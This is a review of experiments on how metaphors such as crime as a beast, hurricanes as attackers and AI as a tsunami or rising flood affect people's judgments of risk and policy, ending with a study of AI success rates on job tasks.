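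The reanalysis covered the 350 people in the largest Steen experiment who had read one of the original metaphorical texts, and 526 people from a new experiment. Under the old classification, people who had read about a *virus* seemed keener on enforcement than those who had read about a beast (p = 0.046), the opposite of the original finding. When neighbourhood watch was counted as reform, the beast group was keener on enforcement, at 34.0% against 29.6% for the virus group (p = 0.041).

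The new ratings are a good reason for the change. But the direction of the result depends on how researchers classify one of the five answers, which combines two proposals that people might well judge differently. The figures for individual policies also support the theory less than the totals do. Only neighbourhood watch showed a reliable difference, with 32% of people who had read about a virus putting it first, compared with 20% of those who had read about a beast. The beast version did not clearly increase support for street patrols (28% against 24%), and support for longer prison sentences was 6% in both groups.

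To avoid the ambiguous answer, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and educational reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. They reported this as significant (p = 0.039), based on a test of whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. That test is fair only if the two groups are the same size, because most people preferred patrols whichever metaphor they had read. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

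### What the two sides still disagree about

One disagreement is whether a literal version can serve as a control. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that "problem" is not neutral, and that replacing "beast" with it changes much more than whether the sentence is metaphorical. They asked 248 people to rate how severe crime seemed in different wordings, on a scale of about 100 points. "Beast" scored 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" only 58.

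This is a fair point about "problem", but a control is still useful, because someone deciding whether to call crime a beast wants to know what would happen if they used ordinary words instead. In 2011 the two researchers themselves used the report without a metaphor, from the synonym experiment, to suggest that both metaphors had influenced people. Support for enforcement was 64% to 65% with that report, compared with 71% for the beast and 54% for the virus. In 2015 they wrote that deleting the metaphor produces a different text, not a neutral one.

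In the same ratings, "horrific problem" scored 81, about the same as "beast". If someone warning about a technology only wants the danger to sound serious, a strong adjective may therefore do as well as an animal. The animal would be worth using only if it also implied a particular remedy. However, the participants saw all the wordings side by side and judged how they sounded, so the ratings don't measure how worried each wording would make someone who read it alone.

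The teams also disagree about whether to ask people's opinions before they read the text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that people like to appear consistent, so an early answer may anchor a later one. They also point out, correctly, that researchers don't need an earlier measurement to attribute a difference between groups to the wording, because random assignment already allows this. But early answers cannot explain why Steen and colleagues' last two experiments found no effect, since those experiments asked no questions before the reading.

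Their remaining disagreement is about analysis. Steen and colleagues used people's top two choices in their main test, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky think people consider their first choice most carefully. Steen and colleagues had also checked first choices and found no effect, but they still counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement.

The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than their conclusions suggest. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that changing the metaphor shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other Americans by only 8. In 2015, they put the effect of the metaphor at 5 to 7 points and the gap between Republicans and others at 10 to 20. They added that they had designed the texts to test a single word, not to produce the largest possible change.

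### A German replication

Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the first Addison experiment in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They translated the report and asked 115 students and graduates to write their own proposals. Half of the participants read that crime *was* a beast or a virus, and half read that it was *like* one. This change in wording made no overall difference.

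Among participants whose answers clearly favoured one approach, 43% of the beast group and 24% of the virus group proposed enforcement. Christmann and Göhring describe this as a successful replication, but the evidence is weak. They used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value, here to 0.034. They also left out the 26% of participants who had proposed enforcement and reform equally. When they included these people, as the original researchers had, the difference was no longer significant.

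The sample was also small for detecting an effect like the original one. Christmann and Göhring had planned for a medium-sized effect, but the original was much smaller. The German word for "beast" is also rare and usually describes a person. Thirty other students judged the virus metaphor to be more common and more fitting than the beast metaphor.

The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement in the main experiments. The figures for Steen and colleagues are based on first choices in their largest experiment, with neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement.

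| Experiment | People compared | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, two phrases changed | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2013, choice from a list | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, choice from a list | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |
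| Christmann and Göhring 2016, own proposals | 85 | 43% | 24% |

The differences in the table are largest in experiments where people wrote their own proposals. A metaphor might therefore mainly affect which remedies people think of, and matter less when they choose from a list. However, the fourth experiment of 2011 counts against this explanation, because participants chose from a list of four issues and the gap between beast and virus was still 18 percentage points.

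### Animal words for a violent offender

In the Addison experiments, crime in general was described as a beast, while Vasquez and colleagues studied animal language about a particular violent crime. According to Liu and Chen, describing the criminal's acts in animal terms made people think the offender was more likely to reoffend and led them to choose a harsher punishment.

Here alarm and the response to it rose together, which did not happen in Liu and Chen's own experiments on fraud. The two are linked because people do not expect a predator to reform, so a long sentence looks like a sensible precaution against an offender who resembles one. This inference can be unfair to an offender who would have changed.

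### The average effect of a metaphor

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, did this for experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. The average effect on attitudes was r = 0.07. Here r is the correlation between the type of message and the attitude. For two groups of equal size, it converts into d as follows:

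d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.07 is therefore equivalent to a d of about 0.14. The average reader of the metaphor would be more persuaded than about 56% of the people who read the literal text, and an experiment would need roughly 800 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A later meta-analysis, of studies from 2001 to 2015, found an r of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12), or a d of about 0.18. Most choices about how to word a persuasive message have small effects, typically an r of about 0.11, and both of these results are slightly lower.

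On the same scale, the difference between the beast and virus metaphors in the Addison studies was about 0.18 in the first experiment, 0.12 in the three experiments of 2013 and 0.08 in the choice between two policies. Comparing two metaphors should show a larger effect than comparing one metaphor with a literal text, because the two metaphors are supposed to push people in opposite directions. By that standard, the first result was unusually large but the later ones were not.

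Averages like these may be too high because of publication bias. Experiments that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals than those that find none, so a meta-analysis of published work can miss many null results. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, tried to limit this bias by including doctoral dissertations and conference papers as well as articles and books. This helps, but it still leaves out experiments that nobody wrote up.

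Their meta-analysis covered 91 studies of political messages from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. They distinguished metaphorical words, such as calling an economic crisis a war, from metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls. Messages with either kind of metaphor influenced beliefs and attitudes more than non-metaphorical messages did, and metaphorical concepts had the larger effect.

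That difference is hard to interpret because a news story about who is ahead contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies, and those facts may matter more than the idea of a race. The smaller effect, that of metaphorical words, is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to call AI a tiger. If the speaker goes on to talk about cages, growth and keepers, the comparison becomes more like a metaphorical concept, but the speaker is then also giving the audience new arguments.

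These averages cover very different cases. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, note that the effects vary a good deal between studies and that some metaphors made a text less persuasive. Experiments may also use milder language than politicians do. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors chosen by researchers who analyse political texts were typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments. A frightening comparison could therefore have a larger effect than the average, or it could put people off.

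### When metaphors seem to work better

#### New metaphors

Readers may notice a fresh metaphor more and take some pleasure in working it out. Ahrens and colleagues tested this with an invented newspaper article that called for the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two fictional countries. In one sentence, for example, the region would be "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a newer one) or "involved" in it (literal).

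In a 310-word article, the new metaphors led readers to rate the text's quality higher, and readers who rated it higher also thought better of the policy. In a 159-word article, the new metaphors struck readers as novel, readers who found the wording novel liked the text more, and those who liked it more supported the policy more. Both are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than a difference in support between the groups. The researchers assigned the wording at random, but they could not assign how much each person liked the text, and people may like an article because they already agree with it.

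#### Short texts and early metaphors

Only the shorter of Liu and Chen's two fraud messages had any effect, so they suggest that metaphors may be most useful in formats such as banners. But the longer message also contained far more metaphors, so its length may not be why it had no effect. In Steen and colleagues' experiments, repeating the metaphor through supporting metaphors also made no difference to people's choice of policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky still expect extending and repeating a metaphor to increase its influence.

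Only one comparison, between two of the 2011 experiments, supports putting a metaphor early. The difference was statistically significant and fits the idea that people use the metaphor to interpret what they read next. A speaker who compares AI to a tiger at the end of a long technical talk might therefore achieve less than one who does so at the start.

#### People without settled views

The most consistent finding is that metaphors have less influence on people who already know a subject or have made up their minds about it. Liu and Chen's results fit this pattern, since the only effect they found was among people with no experience of fraud. They also describe an experiment in which comparing a company's bankruptcy to a car crash led people to blame its chief executive more, but had less effect on people who were confident they understood bankruptcies. Christmann and Göhring report that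 in another of their studies, metaphors about German political issues such as the refugee crisis changed the opinions only of people who knew little about those issues.

Political commitment may work in the same way. In the 2013 experiments, the beast metaphor made Democrats and Independents 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, but Republicans 3 points less likely. Only 155 Republicans took part, too few for a reliable comparison, but the difference was significant when Thibodeau and Boroditsky added data from 2011. Republicans already favored enforcement much more than the others did, so many of them may have had a firm opinion before reading.

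Steen and colleagues note that research on framing in general is less consistent, and that some studies find larger effects in people with some political knowledge. They also mention a hypothesis that could explain their own results: a metaphor affects people's opinions only if they need it to understand the subject, and most people can understand a rise in crime without one. AI is harder to picture, so if the hypothesis is right, comparing it to an animal should influence opinions more than comparing crime to a beast did in the Addison experiments.

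## Storms, viruses and markets described as attackers

The Addison experiments did not measure alarm or caution, but researchers who study storms, fires and disease have measured both. The texts in their studies use hostile-agent wording, which describes a hazard as an attacker with intentions. For example, a hurricane will "make landfall at" a town in one version and is "poised to strike" it in another.

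### Why an attacker seems more dangerous

People who think about a storm as they would about a person or an animal may conclude that it will probably do some damage, and that it is likely to try again if it fails the first time. Those conclusions follow for an attacker, who is trying to do harm, but not for a storm, which goes where the winds steer it.

Intention does make harm seem worse when the attacker is a person. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, found that people rated identical harms as greater if somebody had meant to cause them. People also gave higher estimates of the financial cost of intended harms, and the gap remained when the researchers rewarded accuracy. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports the same pattern among judges, attorneys and people with no legal training. The judges and attorneys rated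 accidental harms as less severe than other people did, but rated intentional harms about the same, so the gap was if anything wider for them.

This evidence is about people who had intentions, and hardly anyone thinks a hurricane does. Ames and Fiske also attributed the whole effect to people's desire to blame somebody, and it is hard to blame a storm. Their result therefore makes the mechanism plausible for hazards but does not establish it.

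Describing a threat as an enemy might also make it seem less threatening, because people dislike uncertainty and an enemy with a goal is easier to predict than a random process. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, surveyed 289 people in Britain about COVID-19. Those more inclined to see minds or purposes in nature found the pandemic less uncertain and less threatening, yet reported changing their behaviour more. The survey did not vary how the virus was described, so it cannot show what effect calling it an enemy would have had.

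### Stock prices that climb

Researchers can more easily test, in settings where nobody is in danger, whether people expect an agent to keep going. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) used the stock market, where one day's movement barely predicts the next day's. They distinguished agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", from object metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq was pushed higher". People usually explain an object's movement by outside forces, which may stop, and an agent's movement by a lasting goal. The same habit leads basketball fans to expect a player who has just scored several baskets to score again.

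In the experiment, students at Cornell University saw a day's prices for the Nasdaq index together with a television commentator's description, which used agent metaphors, object metaphors or neither. They saw six such days, three on which the index had risen and three on which it had fallen. After each, they predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The researchers subtracted the average prediction after falls from the average after rises, so a higher score means a stronger expectation that the trend will continue.

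When the prices appeared as a chart, students who had read agent metaphors scored 1.51, compared with 0.55 for object metaphors and 0.42 for plain descriptions. When the same prices appeared as a table, the scores were 1.05, 0.75 and 0.93, and the wording made no reliable difference. Morris and colleagues think a line on a chart looks more like something moving, and so makes it easier to imagine an agent behind it.

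The students may simply have taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator believed in the trend. Morris and colleagues argue that the wording would then have had just as strong an effect with a table as with a chart. But for the students' own predictions, the difference between charts and tables was not statistically significant. Another analysis in the paper suggests that the wording changed what students thought the commentator expected, which in turn changed their own predictions. The simpler explanation may therefore be largely right. The sample size is also unclear, since the paper reports 64 students but its test statistics imply about 108.

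The same explanation could apply to warnings about natural hazards. A reporter who writes that a hurricane is "poised to strike" seems to expect a disaster, and readers may be responding to that expectation.

### Hurricane Lee

*Mother Nature's Fury* (Hauser and Fleming, 2021) is the most thorough test of hostile-agent wording, with three experiments and 1,936 participants in total. Hauser and Fleming first checked whether English speakers associate attackers with danger, using a word-embedding model, a program that learns from a large body of text (here Google News) which words appear in similar contexts. They measured how much closer a set of words was to terms such as "deadly" than to terms such as "safe", and expressed the difference as g, an effect size very similar to d. It was 1.35 for attacker words such as "enemy" and "monster", 0.65 for vehicle words such as "car", and 0.12 for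 1,000 randomly chosen words.

The researchers included vehicles as a second control. Describing a hurricane as a vehicle suggests movement and direction, but no intent to hurt anyone.

In the first experiment, 363 Americans imagined living in Nags Head, a beach town in North Carolina, and read a short news report about the approaching Hurricane Lee. The report's wording differed between versions in five places.

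| Part of the report | Literal | Vehicle | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lee did to the Virgin Islands | "swept through" | "rumbled over" | "battered" |
| What it is doing now | "gaining energy" | "refueling" | "gaining strength" |
| Its course | "predicted to make landfall at" | "veering towards" | "poised to strike" |
| Why the National Guard is coming | "to help" | "to help" | "as reinforcements" |
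| What the town will soon do | "feel Hurricane Lee's arrival" | "be Hurricane Lee's next stop" | "feel Hurricane Lee's fury" |

People who read the attacker version expected more damage on every measure. Their median estimate was 200 destroyed homes, compared with 100 for the literal version and 150 for the vehicle version. They expected a median of 21 deaths, compared with 10 for each of the other versions, and 8 days without power, compared with 7 for the literal version and 6 for the vehicle version. The differences between the attacker and literal versions had effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.47. More people who read the attacker version also said they would evacuate (96%, compared with 90% for the literal version and 88% for the vehicle version).

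The wording did not affect how worried, fearful or anxious people said they would be. The median answer was already 6 out of 7, so there was little room for an increase. Participants also imagined that the hurricane had destroyed their home and said who was to blame, and the wording did not affect those answers either. This suggests that the desire to blame, which explained Ames and Fiske's results, does not explain this study's results.

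Ratings of severity and caution therefore rose together, unlike in Liu and Chen's fraud experiments. But readers may have expected more destruction because they drew sensible conclusions from the report, not because it described the storm as an attacker. "Battered" implies that the storm has already done damage, which "swept through" does not, and "reinforcements" suggests that the people already there cannot cope.

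The second experiment described a flash flood in Kingston, Ontario, to 636 American and Canadian participants. In the attacker version, a "monster flood" would "creep" into the town centre and the armed forces had come "to tame it". In the vehicle version, the flood would "veer" into the centre and the armed forces had come to help. There was no literal version, because people in a pretest had found it less vivid. The attacker wording slightly raised the damage people expected (d = 0.15). It also raised the share who would pack an evacuation bag and an emergency kit from 86% to 91%.

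### Adding a forecast

A metaphor might influence people only when they have no better information. To test this, Hauser and Fleming repeated the flood experiment with 937 new participants and added one of three sentences to the report, saying that forecasters expected a minor flood, expected a major one, or could not predict its severity.

Even when people read a forecast, the attacker wording raised expected damage by 0.19 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.20). The increase was 0.13 points when forecasters expected a minor flood, 0.17 when they could not tell and 0.25 when they expected a major one, but the differences between these increases were small enough to be due to chance. The forecast had a much larger effect than the wording. People who read the "major" forecast expected 1.27 points more damage than people who read the "minor" one, nearly seven times the increase from the attacker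 wording.

The effect on caution was less clear. Of the people who read the attacker version, 87% would prepare to evacuate, compared with 83% of those who read the vehicle version, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). When the researchers pooled all three experiments, the attacker wording reduced the share of people who would stay put or make no preparations by 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 8).

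That means one more person taking precautions for every 20 who read the warning. This could still be worthwhile, because most people already intend to leave and the warning is needed for the few who do not. In the hurricane experiment, the share who would stay was 10% with the literal wording and 4% with the metaphor. However, the pooled figure combines leaving town with packing a bag, which is much easier.

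Hauser and Fleming recommend describing an event as a hostile agent when forecasters expect it to be severe and the authorities strongly advise people to leave. But they think a mandatory evacuation order would be far more effective.

### Monster wildfires

Journalists often use this sort of language. Matlock, Coe and Westerling (2017), in *Monster wildfires and metaphor in risk communication*, found 124 sentences containing "monster wildfire" in American television news between 2009 and 2015. Reporters and presenters spoke all of them, usually at the start of a story. In about three quarters of the sentences, the fire was doing something, such as racing through a state or threatening homes.

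*Fire, wind, and lies*, a study of 135 *Los Angeles Times* articles about the fires of January 2025, likewise found that most metaphors compared the fires to something else, often a human, animal or mythical agent. Making Science Public (2026) gives examples from coverage of these fires, including flames that "devoured" and "mowed down" whole communities.

Matlock and colleagues also ran two experiments with students in California. In the first, 101 students read a 79-word report about a wildfire 20 miles away. Half read about a "monster wildfire" that had "swallowed several houses", and half about a "major wildfire" that had "burned several houses". On average, the "monster" group thought the fire would burn 2,907 acres, and the "major" group 19. The "monster" group also expected more destroyed homes (71 against 22) and more deaths (17 against 3).

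The second experiment had 151 participants and changed only the word "major" to "monster". The average estimates were 2,097 acres against 103, and 222 homes against 15. The estimates of deaths, 59 against 4, did not differ significantly.

These gaps look enormous partly because people could type any number, so a few very large answers can dominate an average. For example, the average of 59 deaths has a standard error of 42, which is about what one or two huge guesses among 75 people would produce. Hauser and Fleming had the same problem with their open questions, so they compared the ranks of the answers instead, which limits the influence of any single answer.

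Whether to evacuate is a yes-or-no question, so it avoids this problem. The table shows the answers from all five experiments. In the last two, participants answered a question about preparing to evacuate, and the control was the vehicle wording.

| Hazard and text | People compared | Control wording | Attacker wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire, several phrases changed | 101 | 90% | 100% |
| Wildfire, one word changed | 151 | 79% | 91% |
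| Hurricane | 256 | 90% | 96% |
| Flood | 636 | 86% | 91% |
| Flood with a forecast | 937 | 83% | 87% |

All five differences are in the same direction, but they range from 10 to 12 percentage points in the two smallest experiments and are only 4 in the largest. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large difference, so small published experiments tend to overestimate effects. The hazards and controls also differ between experiments, so sample size may not be the whole reason. The true effect of this wording is probably closer to 5 points than to 10.

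It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from hostility. In English, "monster" can mean very big, so someone who expects a monster wildfire to burn more land than a major one may only be responding to the size the word implies. None of these experiments compared "monster" with an equally strong literal word such as "gigantic". That comparison would be useful because people in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's ratings thought a "horrific problem" sounded about as severe as a beast.

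The effect may also wear off. Preliminary results in *Fighting the raging beasts' blaze*, a study of 161 local news reports, suggest that journalists often used monster-like words for wildfires regardless of how threatening the fires were. Residents who notice this have good reason to ignore the words. Hauser and Fleming make a similar point about people in disaster-prone areas, who remember past warnings that turned out to be overblown. Participants in all these experiments read only one report, so the results cannot show whether the effect weakens after people read many of them.

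Describing a hazard as an attacker can also suggest the wrong remedy. UC Merced's *Igniting Our Response to Wildfires* (2025) describes a study by Tyler Marghetis and Teenie Matlock of beast and war metaphors in television news. Fire is normal in many forests, and land managers deliberately burn undergrowth so that later fires have less fuel. Describing fire as an invading army makes any burning landscape look like a defeat. The beast metaphor fits deliberate burning a little better, because people can drive a beast away by removing its food.

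### Influenza as a beast, riot, army or weed

*Getting Ahead of Illness* (Scherer, Scherer and Fagerlin, 2015) compared a literal description of seasonal flu as a virus with metaphors that described it as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed. In three experiments, one with 167 students and two online with about 300 people each, the metaphors made people more willing to get vaccinated.

The metaphors had no significant effect on how likely or severe people thought flu was, how they felt about it, how much control they thought they had or how well they understood it. People therefore became more cautious without becoming measurably more alarmed, and the researchers could not identify why. Hostility is not an obvious explanation, because the weed metaphor does not imply any intent to harm.

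In the second experiment, the effect appeared only among people who were vaccinated in some years and not in others, plausibly because people who always or never get the vaccine have less to decide. Participants in two of the experiments could also request an e-mail reminder to get vaccinated. Requesting a reminder is closer to real behaviour than stating an intention, but the metaphors' effect on requests was unclear.

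A much larger experiment involving two of the same researchers found no effect. In *Prior Vaccination and Effectiveness of Communication Strategies Used to Describe Infectious Diseases*, Valley, Scherer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 16,401 people in 11 countries. Participants read an invented news article that described a flu pandemic in the vocabulary of infection, war or gardening. In the war version, the flu was invading the country like an army. Neither metaphor changed people's intention to get vaccinated, whether or not they had been vaccinated in the previous two years.

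With about 5,500 people per version, the experiment could have detected an overall effect size of roughly 0.05. Other wording did affect people's willingness to get vaccinated, which was higher when the article said health officials were confident the outbreak would be bad than when it said it was too early to tell and the flu might be mild.

Unlike the earlier study, the later one was about a pandemic, used a longer text and did not test the beast or the riot. But the larger experiment is much better evidence on whether calling flu an army makes people want a vaccine. The metaphor may even backfire in other areas of medicine, since Hauser and Fleming cite research in which enemy metaphors for cancer weakened some intentions to prevent it.

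### What carries over to a technology

Almost everyone who read about Hurricane Lee already knew that hurricanes destroy houses and that leaving town is a good way to survive one. About 90% would have left anyway, and the attacker wording persuaded a few more. Readers of a warning about a new technology may disagree about whether the technology is dangerous at all, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether attacker wording would convince the doubters.

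The group who read that forecasters expected only a minor flood are the closest equivalent to people who hear experts publicly say that a technology is safe. Calling the flood a monster raised the damage this group expected by 0.13 points, while the forecast lowered it by about a point compared with no forecast. Describing such a technology as an attacker will therefore probably do little to change people's minds.

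It is also clearer how to protect oneself from a storm or the flu than from AI. One person can evacuate or get a flu vaccine in a day, and most people know how. Somebody who believes that AI is "poised to strike" could support a law, vote for a particular candidate or stop using a product, but they would first have to work out which of these would help. Hostile-agent wording will therefore probably raise people's estimates of the harm a technology could do, perhaps by an effect size of about 0.2, but there is much less reason to expect it to increase support for any particular policy.

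Describing a technology as an agent may also make people expect its progress to continue, as the students did with the Nasdaq. Such an expectation doesn't affect whether a storm arrives, but people who think a technology will advance regardless may see less point in trying to slow it down. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

Readers also know that a hurricane's "fury" is a figure of speech, so they don't expect evidence for it. But a statement that AI is about to attack could be literally true or false, because an AI agent can break into a company's computers. Some readers will want evidence for that statement.

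## Waves and tsunamis in warnings about AI and other technologies

The hurricane reports in Hauser and Fleming's experiments described a storm as if it were a hostile attacker. People who compare AI to a wave seldom describe it as hostile. They use the comparison to make claims about how soon AI will change people's lives, how many people it will affect, and whether anyone can still do something about it.

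### Amodei's tsunami

Amodei made his remark in a February 2026 interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. When Kamath asked whether his outlook had changed, Amodei said that technical work on controlling AI had gone slightly better than he expected and public awareness slightly worse. He said that models were getting close to human intelligence, yet society did not seem to recognise what was about to happen. He compared this to people seeing a tsunami on the horizon and telling each other that it was "just a trick of the light".

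His main claim is therefore about denial and lack of time. He did not describe what the wave would do to the town or say that nobody could stop it. He then complained that governments had not acted because the public was unaware of the risks, and criticised the view that AI should advance as fast as possible.

The comparison makes doubters look foolish by assuming what they dispute, that the wave is real. In the story, someone who thinks AI is still far from human intelligence is like a bather who mistakes a wall of water for a reflection. People on a real beach would soon find out who was right, but the evidence about AI comes from many different tests over several years, and people can reasonably disagree about how to interpret it.

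The comparison also fits Amodei's remedy badly. A tsunami that people can already see leaves them minutes to get away, while the regulation he wants takes months or years to pass. Later in the interview he used a comparison that suits his policy much better, saying that developing AI is like driving a car towards a good place on a road with trees and potholes. He said people need to steer around them and might occasionally have to slow down, "probably temporarily". A car has a driver and a brake, so this comparison implies that somebody is in control. Angelo quoted the tsunami comparison in his report on the interview but left out the car, so his readers got the warning but not the comparison that illustrates how to respond.

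### Georgieva's labour market and Noonan's beach

In May 2024, Kristalina Georgieva, who runs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that AI would hit the labour market like a tsunami. As Confino (2024) reported in *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns*, she told an audience in Zurich that there was "very little time to get people ready for it". She made the same comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. She expected AI to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% worldwide, the same figures that the IMF had published two years earlier.

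The 60% of jobs that AI "affects" includes jobs it improves as well as jobs it eliminates, according to Georgieva's remarks, which Enoch quotes at length in *Kristalina Georgieva*. She said that AI had already enhanced one in ten jobs in advanced economies, and that people in those jobs earn more and spend more in local restaurants, which creates work for others. Total employment seemed to have risen slightly as a result. The tsunami analogy leaves out these benefits. She was worried about two groups: young people, because AI takes over the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, and workers whose jobs stay the same but now pay less.

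Georgieva's tsunami metaphor conveys speed and breadth but hides that some people gain from AI. Like Amodei, she told her audience to "wake up", but she proposed different remedies. According to The Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026), she wanted countries to invest in skills, which is a way to prepare for AI rather than restrain it. But she also said her biggest worry was the lack of guardrails, which make sense only if people can influence how AI develops.

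The columnist Peggy Noonan drew a bleaker conclusion from the same scene. In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, people on a beach see the wave and think it is huge and they can't stop it. They wonder whether to run, and which way. At the end, she asks whether the land is "flat all around", leaving them nowhere to go.

Amodei's bathers do not believe the wave is coming, whereas Noonan's are certain of it but don't know what to do. Noonan also says outright that people cannot stop the wave, which Amodei had left listeners to infer or ignore. Her column gives readers good reason to be alarmed but little reason to support any particular precaution. The practical advice she passes on, from the AI executive Matt Shumer, is for individuals to learn to use AI seriously and concentrate on work that is hard to replace.

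A speaker who calls a technology a "tsunami" therefore has little control over which lesson the audience draws. One listener may conclude that people should start paying attention, another that workers need training, and a third that the situation is hopeless.

### A long swell and a rising flood

In other comparisons with water, people have more time. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in 2023. The opening, reprinted in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), moves from flood myths to the history of technology. Suleyman argues that ever since fire and stone tools, almost every important technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has spread around the world. He expects AI and synthetic biology to do the same. His wave is more like a long ocean swell than a tsunami, since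 it builds over years and is one of a series.

Suleyman calls great walls of water "unstoppable, uncontrollable, uncontainable", and writes that containing the new wave appears to be impossible. At the end of the book, he explains how to contain it. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI’s Wave*, trace this change through three of his chapter titles: "Containment Is Not Possible", "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". The steps include much more safety research, independent checks of safety measures, export controls to buy time, and international treaties.

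As Mitcham and Fuchs note, Suleyman thinks that people can slow the wave, though perhaps only for a while and in some places. This is a sensible claim about a technology, but it does not fit the metaphor. His remedies depend on ways AI differs from a wave, above all that people build and sell it. Mitcham and Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. They also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI projects everywhere. Suleyman partly anticipates this doubt when he admits that there is not yet a functioning "we" to contain the technology.

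In a passage from the late 1990s, quoted in *AI: The Great Flood*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared improving computers to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities. Higher ground represents abilities that are harder for machines, and the peaks include locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Half a century earlier, the flood had covered the lowlands, where human calculators and record clerks worked. It had since reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

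Moravec gave a way to measure how fast his flood is rising. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' hardware does. He predicted that in the 2020s, cheap machines would have enough processing power and memory to match the human brain. Readers can check that forecast against the price of computers, but Amodei's horizon metaphor includes no comparable measure.

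The natural response to a slow flood is to move uphill, into work that machines cannot yet do. Shumer in effect advises this when he recommends jobs that depend on trust built up over years, physical presence or a licence to take legal responsibility. In an example Amodei gave Kamath, radiologists have already made this move. Hinton once predicted that AI would replace them. According to Amodei, AI now reads scans better than they do, but there are no fewer radiologists, because they now spend their time guiding patients through the scan and talking to them.

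Moving uphill works only while some land is still dry. Moravec expected the dry land to run out and proposed that people "build Arks" and live at sea. Shumer warned that AI is also getting better at whatever people retrain for. Amodei thought it possible, maybe likely, that AI would eventually be better than people at basically everything.

| Comparison | Speed | Whom it reaches | Natural response |
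|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami (Amodei, Georgieva, Noonan) | Minutes or hours | Everyone on the shore at once | Believe the warning and run |
| Long swell (Suleyman) | Years | Everyone, as the technology gets cheaper | Contain it, channel it or buy time |
| Rising flood (Moravec) | Decades | One kind of work after another | Move uphill, then build an ark |

### Does automation arrive as a crashing wave or a rising tide?

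These comparisons imply different predictions about work, which researchers have begun to test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked at how an AI model's success rate changes with the time a task takes a human.

If the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, models complete nearly all tasks below a certain length and fail at nearly all longer ones. Each new model raises that length, and people whose tasks were slightly too long see AI go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a short time. The researchers call this a crashing wave. If the success rate falls gently, each new model does somewhat better on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

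They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those in which AI could plausibly save at least 10% of the time. This left 6,648 tasks that involve working with text. They wrote 12,078 specific examples of these tasks and gave each one to five of 41 AI models. People with experience of the work then made more than 60,000 evaluations, scoring the answers from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of them. Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, meaning that the manager could use them without edits, and 27% scored 9, meaning that they were better than an average worker's.

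To measure how steeply success falls with length, the researchers fitted this model:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(time the task takes a human)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β is the change in the log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27. They found a β of −1.08 in data from METR, an AI evaluation group that had tested models mainly on programming and research tasks.

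If a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, then with a β of −0.27 it would succeed at about 66% of six-minute tasks and 53% of ten-hour tasks. With a β of −1.08, it would succeed at 82% of six-minute tasks but 34% of ten-hour tasks.

The models' improvement also fits the tide comparison, though it was fast. Newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continues, by 2030 AI will complete most of the tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time.

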